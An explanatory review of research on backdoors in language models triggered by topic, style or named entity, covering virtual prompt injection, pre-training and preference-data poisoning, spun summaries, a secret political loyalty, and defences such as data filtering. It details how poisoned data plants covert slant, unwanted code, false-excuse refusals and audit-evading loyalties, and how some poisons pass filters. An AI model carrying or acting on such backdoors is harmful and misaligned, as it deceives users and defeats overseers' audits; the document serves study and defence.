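# Persistence of Backdoors Triggered by Topic, Style or Entity

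## What it means for a backdoor to key on meaning

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input has a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On other inputs the model behaves much as a clean one would, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic procedure. The attacker inserts a rare word into some of the training examples, relabels those examples with the answer the attacker wants, and trains the model on them together with clean ones. The model learns its proper task from the clean examples and learns from the others to give the attacker's answer whenever the rare word appears.

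Chatbots write text instead of choosing labels, which gives attackers more options. The payload can now be a paragraph of slanted opinion or an unwanted line of code. The trigger can be the style of a question or something about its meaning, such as its topic or a person or company it concerns. These are semantic triggers, while a fixed-string trigger is a particular word, phrase or character sequence.

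Most people who use a model did not train it from scratch, and many train it further before relying on it. It therefore matters in practice whether a backdoor survives that further training. Researchers have mostly studied this question for backdoors triggered by fixed strings. There is less evidence on backdoors triggered by topics, entities or styles, and interpreting it requires some care over definitions.

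### Where poisoned examples get in

A language model is trained in several rounds. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good answers. In safety training, they push it towards helpful and harmless replies, using more example answers, pairs of answers with the better one labelled, or reinforcement learning, in which a second model (the reward model) scores each reply. A company that downloads the finished model may then train it again on its own data. This last round is called clean fine-tuning if the data contains no poisoned examples.

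An attacker can intervene at any of these points. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pre-training data. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data under the attacker's control. They argue that 0.1% is realistic based on an earlier estimate that a well-timed attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia before its text goes into a public snapshot. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of their pre-training mixture, so such an attacker could alter about 0.27% of the whole.

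Instruction tuning needs far less data, and much of it comes from outsiders. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset or works as a data annotator. Later in training, an attacker can target the reward model, which then passes the trigger's effect on to the language model it helps to train, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers who edit a finished model's weights directly, and attackers who share a poisoned adapter, a small file of extra weights that users download and merge into a model they already have. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where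 the attacker is the company that built the model, which has no need to hide the poison and can use as much of it as it likes.

Studies usually measure the dose by the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker supplied. Yan and colleagues used a rate of 1% in their main experiments, or 520 examples out of 52,000. The rate can mislead when comparing studies whose datasets differ greatly in size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a string that made models write gibberish, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in the fine-tuning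 experiments, so the number is more useful to report than the rate alone.

### One payload, four triggers

The difference between kinds of trigger is easiest to see with the payload held still. Suppose the payload is that the model answers with contempt for whatever the user asked about. An attacker could attach it to any of four triggers (the examples are invented):

| Kind of trigger | What switches the payload on | A near miss that should not | Who sets it off |
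|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | The nonsense word "velqor" anywhere in the question | The same question with "velqar" | Someone who knows the word |
| Topic | Any question about nuclear power | A question about coal power | Anyone curious about energy |
| Entity | Any question concerning one particular carmaker | A question about its main rival | Anyone shopping for a car |
| Style | Any question in the manner of a Victorian letter | The same question in plain modern English | Whoever happens to write that way |

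A one-line program can check whether a question contains "velqor", but not whether it is about nuclear power. Two careful people could disagree about whether a question on French electricity prices counts, since France gets most of its electricity from reactors, and the attacker cannot settle every such case in advance. Yan and colleagues define their triggers by description, such as "discussing Joe Biden", because nobody can list every question that fits. The attacker supplies examples from inside the topic, and the model infers the topic's boundary from them.

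String triggers and meaning triggers also differ in how often they come up by accident. An attacker choosing a string picks one that people rarely type. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), which describes an attack whose trigger word appears in the model's own replies, requires a good trigger to have low background frequency. Its trigger, "dormant", was chosen using word counts from three large collections of text, including chat logs. The payload of a string backdoor therefore mostly stays hidden until somebody inserts the string. Topics, however, come up every day. Yan and colleagues consider this the special harm of their attack, because it affects ordinary users who have done nothing unusual. This also exposes the attacker, because a tester who asks about nuclear power will see the payload, whether or not she recognises it as one.

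Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. When the trigger is a fixed string, testers can add it to any set of questions and count the payloads. A topic trigger requires new questions on that topic. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 for each topic and limited how closely any of them could resemble the training questions. The payload also affects how the answers are scored. A text search can find an injected line of code, but researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is hostile. A 40% success rate for a hostile opinion and a 95% rate for a fixed phrase are therefore not directly comparable.

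Leakage is the payload appearing on inputs outside the trigger. To measure it, researchers test near misses like those in the table. Yan and colleagues trained a model to insert a stray line of code whenever it wrote Python. The line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers and in 3.0% of answers to questions about Java, a neighbouring language. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used a trigger with two parts, an entity and a context. The model was to encourage users with extreme views, but only where acting on those views would help one particular politician. The training data included many conversations with the wrong politician or the wrong context, in which the model refused. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data misfired on none of 100 conversations about other politicians. Without the refusals, it misfired on 19%, mostly for politicians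 who resembled the intended one, as though it had learned a category instead of a person. How closely a backdoor keeps to its semantic trigger therefore depends heavily on the training examples just outside that trigger, and an attacker who omits them gets a wider backdoor than intended.

String triggers don't always need an exact match either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work. If the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, for example, the opening bar and the first five letters may be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also draw out the harmful answers. However, Souly and colleagues found that strings resembling the trigger rarely produced the payload in their models.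 The results probably depend on which variants each group tried. At worst, a string trigger also responds to variants of its own spelling, which hardly anybody types.

Different groups in this field use the same word for different things. Das and colleagues call fixed strings "syntactic", whereas *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses that word for attacks that key on sentence structure, which it places between attacks that key on particular words and its own, which keys on emotional style. *Lethe* (2025) calls topic and style triggers "triggerless". In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a "semantic" trigger is a set of one to five ordinary keywords that must all occur in the query, in any order. This is still a condition on words, so a paraphrase that drops one of them does not meet it. Li and colleagues suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of conditional patterns, a definition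 broad enough to cover all of these.

A year stated in the prompt, which served as a trigger in the sleeper-agents experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is a borderline case. Written as four digits, it is a string that a program can find, but it is also a statement about the world, and it will appear constantly in ordinary prompts once that year arrives. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes a related attack, called Sleeper Cell, on models that operate software tools, in which the malicious tool use stays dormant until a time condition is met. To find out whether a model has learned the digits or the date, one could test it on prompts that imply the year without stating it, for example by mentioning a recent election, and the trigger is semantic if the payload appears there too.

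### Trigger, payload and stage

A finding that a topic backdoor outlasts a string backdoor is evidence about the effect of trigger type only if both backdoors had the same payload and were inserted at the same stage of training. Studies often change two of these factors (trigger type, payload and training stage) at once, and sometimes all three.

Zhang and colleagues planted four attacks during pre-training, each at a rate of 0.1%. In three of them, a string made the model write gibberish, repeat its own prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth taught the model to favour one side of a comparison, such as one brand of printer over another. Their summary lists this attack as having no trigger, but the comparison itself acts as one, since the bias shows only when somebody asks about that pair. After instruction tuning and safety training, the bias had survived and the compliance with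 harmful requests had not. This doesn't show that triggers based on meaning outlast strings, because the gibberish attack also used a string and survived even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data. The gibberish and harmful compliance attacks had the same kind of trigger and were planted at the same stage, so the payload must account for the difference. Safety training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests but doesn't address gibberish, which may be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility that their models, trained only briefly, were too weak to learn the harder payload.

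The stage of training at which a backdoor is planted also makes results hard to compare. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training, and Zhang and colleagues contrasted that finding with their own failed attack. Hubinger's team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning a pre-trained model. The two studies also used different models and payloads, so their disagreement does not show which stage makes backdoors more persistent.

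For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor under conditions matched to their political one. It reached roughly 100% activation in fewer than a thousand samples, while the political backdoor levelled off near 70% after far more training. They attributed the gap to the complexity of the payload. That may be right, but the political backdoor also had a much more complicated trigger, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of the payload.

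Das and colleagues come closest to a clean test. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, using either strings or topics as triggers. A judge model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13. They conclude that semantic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias, but their averages are a reason for caution. The strongest topic attack reached 0.37 in its basic form, against 0.21 and 0.22 for the two string attacks, but it learned from answers written by GPT-4, a much more capable model. Plain fine-tuning on a topic, using the Llama model's own answers as the string attacks did, scored 0.21. In that comparison the kind of trigger made almost no difference, so the strongest attack's advantage may have come mostly from the quality of its poisoned text.

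### How much of a backdoor is left

The remaining definition concerns survival. A common habit is to divide the attack success rate after later training by the rate before it. This works when a clean model never shows the payload. It fails for opinions, because a clean model is sometimes hostile too. The retained effect corrects for this by subtracting the clean model's rate from both figures:

retained effect = (after − clean) / (before − clean)

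In an invented example, a clean model answers negatively on some topic 10% of the time, a backdoored model 70%, and the backdoored model after further training 40%. The backdoor originally added 60 percentage points and 30 remain, so the retained effect is 50%, while the raw ratio of 40 to 70 is 57%. If further training instead brought the rate back to 10%, the retained effect would be zero, but the raw ratio would still be 14%.

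The error can be larger with real baselines. Yan and colleagues found that their clean model was negative in 0% of answers about Joe Biden, 6% about OpenAI and 10% about abortion, while their backdoored models reached 44.5%, 72% and 32%. If later training had completely removed all three backdoors, the raw ratio would have shown 0% left for Biden, 8% for OpenAI and 31% for abortion, so the backdoors would have wrongly appeared to differ in persistence. The stray line of Python doesn't cause this problem because the clean model never wrote it. Semantic triggers are often paired with opinion payloads and string triggers with bizarre ones, so raw ratios tend to make semantic backdoors look more persistent than they are.

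A model without a backdoor can often appear to show the backdoored behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger audited their smallest backdoored model with full knowledge of what to look for, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of the audits. Loyal-looking answers appeared in 70% of the audits of the same model without the backdoor training.

Later training may change how a clean model talks about a subject, so the formula's clean figure beside "after" should come from a clean model that has had the same later training. Zhang and colleagues do this, calling an attack persistent when it has a measurable effect after post-training compared with unpoisoned models. The formula is also unreliable when its denominator is small. Yan and colleagues also steered answers about Joe Biden favourably, but their clean model was already positive 82.5% of the time and the backdoor raised this only to 93%. With 200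 test questions, the whole effect is 21 answers, so if a judge model labels four of them differently, the retained effect moves by 19 points.

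## Virtual prompt injection and the topic as trigger

The best-known way of training a topic trigger into a chatbot is virtual prompt injection (VPI), which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023. In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker slips an extra instruction into the text a model is about to read. In VPI, the attacker poisons the training data instead, and the model learns to answer questions on one subject as if the extra instruction were there. The attacker therefore needs no access to the text the model reads when it is used.

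Yan and colleagues state the intended behaviour as a rule. Take all the instructions that a user might type, and let X_t be those that fit the attacker's description, such as "discussing Joe Biden". They call X_t the trigger scenario. Let p be the attacker's hidden instruction, the virtual prompt, which in this case might ask for a negative description of Biden. The backdoored model M should then answer an instruction x as follows:

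M(x) = the response to x ⊕ p, if x is in X_t

M(x) = the response to x, otherwise

The symbol ⊕ means that p follows x in the same message. A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets the answer that a clean model would give if the user had also asked it to be negative about Biden. A user who asks for a pasta recipe gets a normal answer. Since p can be any instruction, the same rule covers slanted opinions, unwanted code and useful habits. Researchers can also add p to the question openly and compare a model's response with what the backdoored model does unprompted.

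Yan and colleagues note that VPI is strictly a "targeted poisoning attack" and only loosely a "backdoor", because its trigger is the core meaning of the user's question.

### How the examples teach the rule

Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question about the topic with an answer from a capable "teacher" model that was given the virtual prompt. The attacker leaves the prompt out of the training data, so the model being trained has to infer both the topic's boundary and the instruction to be hostile from the examples.

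Fine-tuning can make a model hostile about only one subject because training adjusts the weights to make each answer in the data more probable after its question. A model that became hostile about everything would fit the poisoned answers better but the tens of thousands of ordinary answers worse. A model can fit both only if its hostility depends on the subject. It learns the hostility from the poisoned examples, and learns when not to show it mostly from the ordinary ones. Variety among the poisoned examples also matters. If their questions differ in wording and their answers differ in content, they share little else besides the subject and the slant, so the model learns to connect those two.

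*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) classifies VPI as a context-distilled backdoor. In context distillation, one model answers questions with a prompt in its context, and another model trains on those answers without the prompt. Developers also use this technique for harmless purposes, usually to build in a prompt that should apply to everything, whereas VPI limits the prompt's effect to one topic. Some recent versions define that limit more deliberately. For *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to be negative about a famous person and added matched questions that were not about that person, with neutral answers.

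### How far the answers moved

Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca 7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that its developers had fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They replaced 520 of these examples with poisoned ones, whose answers also came from text-davinci-003. The virtual prompt was an instruction to give subtly more negative answers about the topic where appropriate. Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to label the sentiment of each answer to the test questions.

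The experiment also had two controls. One was a model trained on the same on-topic questions with ordinary answers. The other was the teacher with the virtual prompt written into each question, which represents the most the student could be expected to inherit. The table gives the percentage of negative answers.

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca 7B | 0 | 6 | 10 |
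| Clean Alpaca 7B, virtual prompt typed into the question | 11 | 21 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca 7B with on-topic questions and ordinary answers | 0.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Alpaca 7B with VPI | 44.5 | 72 | 32 |
| Teacher, virtual prompt typed into the question | 44 | 76.5 | 34 |

Training on extra questions about Biden did not make the model negative about him, so the effect came from the slanted answers. The poisoned model was also far more negative than a clean model that was given the instruction in its prompt. Alpaca 7B is not very good at following instructions, and 520 demonstrations changed its answers more than a written instruction did. They made it almost exactly as negative as a much stronger teacher model.

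Steering in the favourable direction also worked, although two of the topics left less room for an increase. Positive answers about OpenAI rose from 82% to 97%, and those about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%.

The backdoor had little effect on the quality of answers to general questions. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the poisoned models 5.0 to 5.2 and the clean one 5.1. Under negative steering, however, the average rating for questions about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3. The teacher model's rating fell by almost the same amount, 2.1 points, when it was given the virtual prompt, so Yan and colleagues attribute the loss to the bias itself and not to a flaw in the training. They also read the answers and found the bias hard to spot without outside sources, which makes it difficult to audit such a model by reading a few of its replies.

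### Few examples are enough, and more soon stop helping

Yan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 26 to 1,040. With 26 examples, or 0.05% of the data, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%. With 52 examples, it was 40%. Increasing the number to 520 added less than five points, and going beyond that added nothing.

They attribute the plateau to test questions that a model cannot answer negatively without answering badly, such as which president Biden served under as vice president or what his key achievements are. The teacher's score in the table supports this account, since the teacher was negative only 44% of the time even when given the instruction. The student learns from the teacher's answers and already matches the teacher by 520 examples, so further examples probably can't make it more negative.

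How deeply a model has learned the behaviour may still change after the success rate levels off. Models trained on 520 and on 1,040 poisoned examples look the same on this test, but one might keep the slant longer under later training. Yan and colleagues did not test for this difference.

Model size had a mixed effect, but larger models gave no protection against steering. Negative steering changed very little between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, probably because both had reached the ceiling. For still larger models the team switched to LoRA, a method that uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. With LoRA, negative answers about Biden rose from 33% in the smallest model to 40.5% in the largest, which had 65 billion parameters.

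### Why OpenAI was easier to steer than abortion

Negative answers rose by 66 percentage points for OpenAI, 44.5 for Biden and 22 for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the difference. People have argued about abortion for decades, and the model was pre-trained on a great deal of that argument, whereas OpenAI is a fairly recent subject. On this view, a model pre-trained on little material about a subject has weaker associations with it, and a few hundred examples can override them.

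This is a hypothesis about three topics, and the teacher's results complicate it. The virtual prompt moved the teacher by 43.5 points on Biden, 72 on OpenAI and 22.5 on abortion. The student picked up 102%, 92% and 98% of those shifts, respectively. By that measure, abortion was no harder to teach than Biden. The teacher had written fewer hostile answers about abortion, perhaps because of its pre-training or because many questions on the topic call for a balanced reply.

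The LoRA results fit the hypothesis better. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this lighter form of training passed on 72% of the teacher's shift for Biden and 81% for OpenAI, but only 16% for abortion, where negative answers rose from 12.5% to 16%. Even the 65-billion-parameter model picked up only a little over half of the shift on abortion. So the student does seem to have some resistance, which full fine-tuning with 520 examples was enough to overcome.

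Two other studies point in the same general direction. When Das and colleagues re-ran VPI in 2026 on a Llama 2 chat model, abortion was the hardest of the three to steer negatively, although the gap nearly closed once each poisoned answer also contained an ordinary one. In a study of planting brand names in a model's answers, a fictional brand was planted more successfully than McDonald's. If the hypothesis is right, later training might undo steering more easily on a much-discussed subject, where the model's older associations counteract the slant, than on an obscure company. These experiments don't test this because they end when the poisoned training ends.

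### How closely the slant stayed on its topic

For each steered topic, Yan and colleagues chose nine others and wrote 200 questions on each, of the same kinds as the original test questions. The steering leaked only slightly into these topics. With the model steered against Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5% (three answers), and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. The largest leakage was to DeepMind, a close neighbour of OpenAI, where the figure rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. Under the abortion backdoor, the figure for euthanasia rose from 7.3% to 10.2%. Topics closer in meaning to the target tended to be affected slightly more. Yan and colleagues note that an attacker could reduce the leakage by adding unbiased examples on neighbouring topics.

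This boundary is tighter than that of Lamerton and Roger's political backdoor, which spilled over to similar politicians unless the training data included near misses. The difference may be because "discussing Joe Biden" is a far simpler trigger than their pairing of politician and context, and nearly every question that fits it contains the word "Biden". A model that had learned only to react to the name would pass all nine contrast tests. Ruling this out would require questions that refer to Biden without naming him, which the experiments don't test separately. The same problem applies to the OpenAI and abortion triggers. The results show that the backdoor distinguishes one subject from its neighbours, but not how much it relies on keywords to do so.

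Yan and colleagues tried two triggers that are types of task. The first was a request for Python code, which was meant to make the model add a harmless print statement. The poisoned model added the line to 39.6% of its Python answers and 3.0% of its Java answers. The Python figure comes from a standard set of 164 programming problems, on which the poisoned model's code worked at least as often as the clean model's. When asked to insert the line, the teacher model did so 95.7% of the time and the clean Alpaca 6.1%.

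They offer three reasons why the code payload was harder to learn than an opinion. The model trained on requests to write code but was tested on completing half-written code. The inserted line could appear anywhere in a program, which gave the model no stable pattern to copy. The line also had nothing to do with the request, so it may have acted as noise. The number of poisoned examples each backdoor needed fits this account. The code backdoor began to work only at 260 examples and levelled off at 1,040, while 26 were enough to make the model negative about Biden. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the code backdoor less well than the smaller one, possibly because larger models are better at ignoring noise.

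The other task trigger was any problem that needed reasoning, and the virtual prompt was a benign instruction to think step by step. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 15.5% and the average answer grew from about 19 words to 69. No single word marks a question as a reasoning problem, so this is better evidence than the Biden results that a backdoor can respond to more than a name. However, the training and test problems came from the same collection and looked much alike, so the model may have relied on their shared format.

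### What happens without a topic

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoPoison, a rival method that helps isolate what the topic contributes. Like virtual prompt injection, AutoPoison trains a model on answers written under a prompt that the attacker then removes. But it takes its questions at random from an ordinary training set, so the payload has no trigger and can appear anywhere.

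Shu and colleagues tried two payloads, one that made models mention McDonald's and one that made them decline harmless requests with a plausible excuse. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of 52,000 training examples, trained models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and tested them on about 15,000 questions written by people. Both payloads worked, and larger models mentioned the brand more readily. One poisoned model listed McDonald's first and Ikea second when asked to name some of Sweden's most famous companies. Llama 2, the most recent model tested, resisted better than two older models of similar size when the poisoning rate was 5% or below. This was also the study in which poisoning worked best with a fictional brand.

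Yan and colleagues ran AutoPoison with their own virtual prompts and the same number of poisoned examples. It produced negative answers to 10.5% of questions about Biden, 34.5% about OpenAI and 22% about abortion, below VPI on every topic, and it never produced the stray line of Python. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoPoison, which was designed to change all answers. A prompt about Joe Biden barely changes the teacher's answers to most randomly chosen questions, which have nothing to do with him, so most of the 520 examples probably taught the model nothing about him. The comparison does show that poisoning on-topic questions gives the attacker a stronger effect on the target topic and, because the other answers stay normal, a backdoor that general testing will miss.

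### Clean examples on the same topic

Yan and colleagues call VPI persistent because nobody has to inject anything while the model is in use. In their main experiments, they measured each model straight after the poisoned training and did not test whether the backdoor survives further training on clean data. The closest they came to testing this was an appendix in which clean examples on the target topic compete with the poisoned ones.

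The team used two topics that already appear in Alpaca's original data, where seven examples mention Biden and 131 ask for Python code. They fixed the poison at 0.5% of the data, or about 260 examples, and varied the number of clean on-topic examples from zero to about 520. The third column of the table gives the poisoned share of all on-topic examples, calculated from those numbers.

| Clean on-topic examples (share of data) | Approximate number | Poisoned share of on-topic examples | Negative answers about Biden | Python answers with the stray line |
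|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.5% | 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

In the Biden column, negative answers fall roughly in proportion to the poisoned share of on-topic examples. If the model imitated a randomly chosen on-topic example each time, they would fall from 44.5% to about 30%, 22%, 18% and 15%, and the measured figures are only slightly lower. Clean examples seem to dilute the negative opinion without cancelling it, since the model kept 29% of the original effect even with two clean examples for every poisoned one.

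The code payload's effect tracked the same proportion until the clean and poisoned examples were equal in number, then fell much faster. With two clean examples for each poisoned one, only 4% of the effect was left. This may be because a program either contains the stray line or does not, so a model that writes the likeliest continuation will write whichever version is more common in its training examples, whereas an opinion can become only somewhat more negative. Clean examples weakened the code payload much more easily than the opinion payload, although the two had similar doses and the same sort of trigger.

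The appendix text gives the largest clean share as 0.1%, but the table has 1.0%, which is almost certainly a misprint. The starting figure of 44.5% is identical to the main result, which came from twice as much poison. Either the steering had already reached its ceiling at 260 examples, as the dose curve suggests, or the row repeats the earlier number. Which explanation is right matters little, because 52 examples alone had produced 40%.

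In the appendix, the model sees clean and poisoned examples in the same training run. Later fine-tuning has no poisoned examples to counteract the clean ones, which ought to make the slant easier to remove. But ordinary fine-tuning data rarely concerns the attacker's topic, which ought to make removal harder. A firm that trains the model on its customer-service records may not give it a single example about abortion, and even Alpaca's 52,000 general-purpose examples had only seven on Biden. The results in the table suggest that the number of clean examples on the topic matters far more than the size of the clean dataset, but they do not show what happens when the model sees those examples only after it has been poisoned.

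Yan and colleagues considered adding clean on-topic data as a defence and saw two drawbacks. A developer can easily add clean examples in the popular programming languages, but cannot cover every subject on which somebody might want to bias the model. The extra data also makes training more expensive.

### Filtering the data and correcting the prompt

They recommend filtering the data before training. A poisoned answer responds to an instruction that has been removed from the example, so it should look like a slightly poor answer to the remaining question. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every training example from 0 to 5 and kept only those that passed a threshold taken from earlier work on data quality. Roughly 9,200 of the 52,002 examples remained.

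Yan and colleagues report that filtering removed most of the poison in most settings, but the results were uneven. A filter that discarded the same share of examples at random would have left about 92 of the 520 poisoned ones. The reported poisoning rates imply that about 3 were left for negative steering on OpenAI, 6 for the code payload, 12 for positive steering on OpenAI and 14 for negative steering on Biden. In these four settings the retrained model behaved about as a clean one would. The filter did little better than chance on abortion, where it left 64 negative and 83 positive examples. For positive steering on Biden it left about 106, and the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%. The backdoor weakened in these last three settings but remained.

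The pattern matches the loss of quality described earlier. Negative steering lowered the model's rating by 2.6 points on questions about OpenAI and 2.0 on Biden, but only 1.0 on abortion, and positive steering lowered it by 0.7 on both Biden and abortion. A filter that removes bad answers catches crude slant but misses mild, well-written slant. Praise for a politician whom the model already praises is hardly an error. AutoPoison's brand answers would probably pass too, since GPT-4 scored them 7.95 on average, against 8.07 for clean answers.

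In the Biden case, filtering eliminated the effect even though 14 of the 520 poisoned examples survived. These made up 0.15% of the smaller dataset, a higher rate than the 0.1% that had earlier produced 40% negative answers. The number of examples may matter more than the rate, as Souly and colleagues found for fixed strings, or the surviving examples may have been the mildest.

Researchers have tested filters on harder cases since 2023. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a language model acting as judge removed every example containing a planted trigger word, but caught fewer than 6% of examples that passed on a sentiment their answers never visibly expressed.

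Yan and colleagues also tried a defence for a model already in use, adding to each question a request for accurate and unbiased answers. It reduced the code payload somewhat and had almost no effect on sentiment in Alpaca 7B. It worked better on gpt-3.5-turbo, a stronger model that they poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where it cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. A clean version of the model answered negatively only 0.5% of the time.

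## Named entities as triggers and targets of sentiment steering

Two of the three subjects that Yan and colleagues steered, Joe Biden and OpenAI, are entities more than topics. In this kind of attack, mentioning the entity triggers the behaviour, and the entity is also what the behaviour favours or attacks. This is useful to anyone who wants to promote a candidate or damage a competitor. A user who asks about a company is also unlikely to find it odd when the answer takes a view of it.

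The trigger and the target of sentiment steering can be different. A model may bring up a company that nobody asked about, or the mention of one person may make it favour something else. Comparing these cases helps show whether a model has learned to react to a word, a person, or that person's interests.

### Summaries with spin

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) attacked models that turn one text into another, mainly a summariser with 140 million parameters trained on about 204,000 BBC articles. They wanted it to summarise normally unless an article contained a chosen name, in which case the summary should still be accurate but more positive. They called this "spin".

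Yan and colleagues later had a capable teacher model write their slanted answers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that no such supply existed, since nobody has a stock of flattering summaries about a new politician, and changed the training procedure instead. During training, a sentiment classifier with frozen weights scored the summariser's output. A summariser gives every word in its vocabulary a probability at each position. Picking a single word would have stopped the classifier's error from flowing back into the summariser, so they passed the classifier a blend of all the words, weighted by probability. The error could then shift the summariser towards positive wording.

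The quantity that training minimised had four parts:

loss = α · A(no name) + (1 − α) · S(name) + (1/c) · [α · A(name) + (1 − α) · S′(no name)]

A measures how far a summary is from the human-written one, and S measures how far it is from the target sentiment. S′ does the same for the opposite sentiment, which stops the spin from spreading to articles without the name. The number α balances accuracy against spin, and c reduces the weight of the last two terms.

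Most of the experiments used "Bolshevik" as the trigger. The clean model wrote positive summaries 41.2% of the time. The attacked model did so 65.3% of the time when the article contained the word and 40.3% when it didn't. The overlap between the attacked model's summaries and human-written ones, measured on a standard scale, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The attack failed on some articles because no coherent summary of them could be positive.

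The classifier scored the whole summary, so the model learned to write positively whenever the name was present, though not necessarily about its bearer. When the name appeared in an article about an escaped lion, the summary called the lion "badass". The trigger was a particular word, which makes it a fixed string by the definition used here, although one that people type naturally. A model trained to react to "Twitter" also reacted unusually strongly to "Facebook", a sign that it had learned more than a string. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to the similar meaning of the two names.

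They also tried fifteen other names. The rise in positive summaries was between 8 and 12 points for seven of them and between 21 and 30 for the other eight. Familiarity does not explain the split, so these results do not support Yan and colleagues' suspicion that a little-known subject is easier to steer than a much-discussed one. "Twitter", "Mozilla" and three invented names were all in the stronger group, and "United Nations" and "David Attenborough" were in the weaker one. The training runs may have settled into stronger or weaker versions of the behaviour, since changing c from 4 to 8 also cut the main result from 65% to 56%.

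Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested what happens when a victim fine-tunes the attacked summariser on clean BBC articles. After 50,000 training steps (the paper calls them epochs), or roughly one pass through the articles at four per step, positive summaries of articles with the trigger fell to 44.8%. This was 3.6 points above the clean model, compared with 24.1 points before fine-tuning, so about 15% of the effect remained. The trigger word "Bolshevik" is presumably rare in BBC news, so the spin seems to have faded without many clean examples that contained it. Training on summaries in general may have been enough, because the spin was a shift in how the model wrote them. Longer training weakened the spin even with the attacker's loss still applied, and after 300,000 steps about 49% of the triggered summaries were positive.

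Other ways of attacking the victim's model worked better. When the attackers used the spun model to write about 80,000 summaries and added them to a clean training set, a new model trained on the mixture was 12.5 points more positive than a clean one. When they spun a general-purpose model that the victim then trained to summarise, the shift was 6.4 points. These figures come from a small, older type of model, and a modern chatbot poisoned with written examples may behave differently.

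### Rewarding answers that mention a brand

Attackers can also promote an entity by poisoning preference data, which developers use late in training and which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled. The attacker supplies pairs in which the answer labelled better mentions the entity in the desired tone, and the model learns to write more answers like it. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) poisoned two widely used preference datasets this way. Adding poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the data was enough to make models mention the chosen entity with the chosen sentiment. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for poisoned preference data, includes a similar attack. In its tests, the effect grew with the poisoning rate, and larger models were not reliably more resistant.

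In these attacks the entity is mainly the payload. The model can bring up the company without the user mentioning it, much like the models that Shu and colleagues trained to mention McDonald's. It therefore doesn't have to learn to distinguish prompts that name the company from prompts that don't. The attack reaches more users but is harder to hide, because a brand that keeps turning up in unrelated answers is easier to notice than a slanted answer to a question about that brand.

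### A loyalty to one politician

In the political backdoor that Lamerton and Roger call a narrow secret loyalty, the model encourages extremists only when their actions would help one politician. The politician is both part of the trigger and the beneficiary of the payload.

Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, was fine-tuned at three sizes on 60,237 synthetic conversations, including refusals to users who lacked extreme intent or supported a different politician. A DeepSeek model and a Meta model wrote the training conversations. Grok-4 wrote the test conversations, using user types and writing styles absent from the training set, so that a model could not score well just by recognising its training material.

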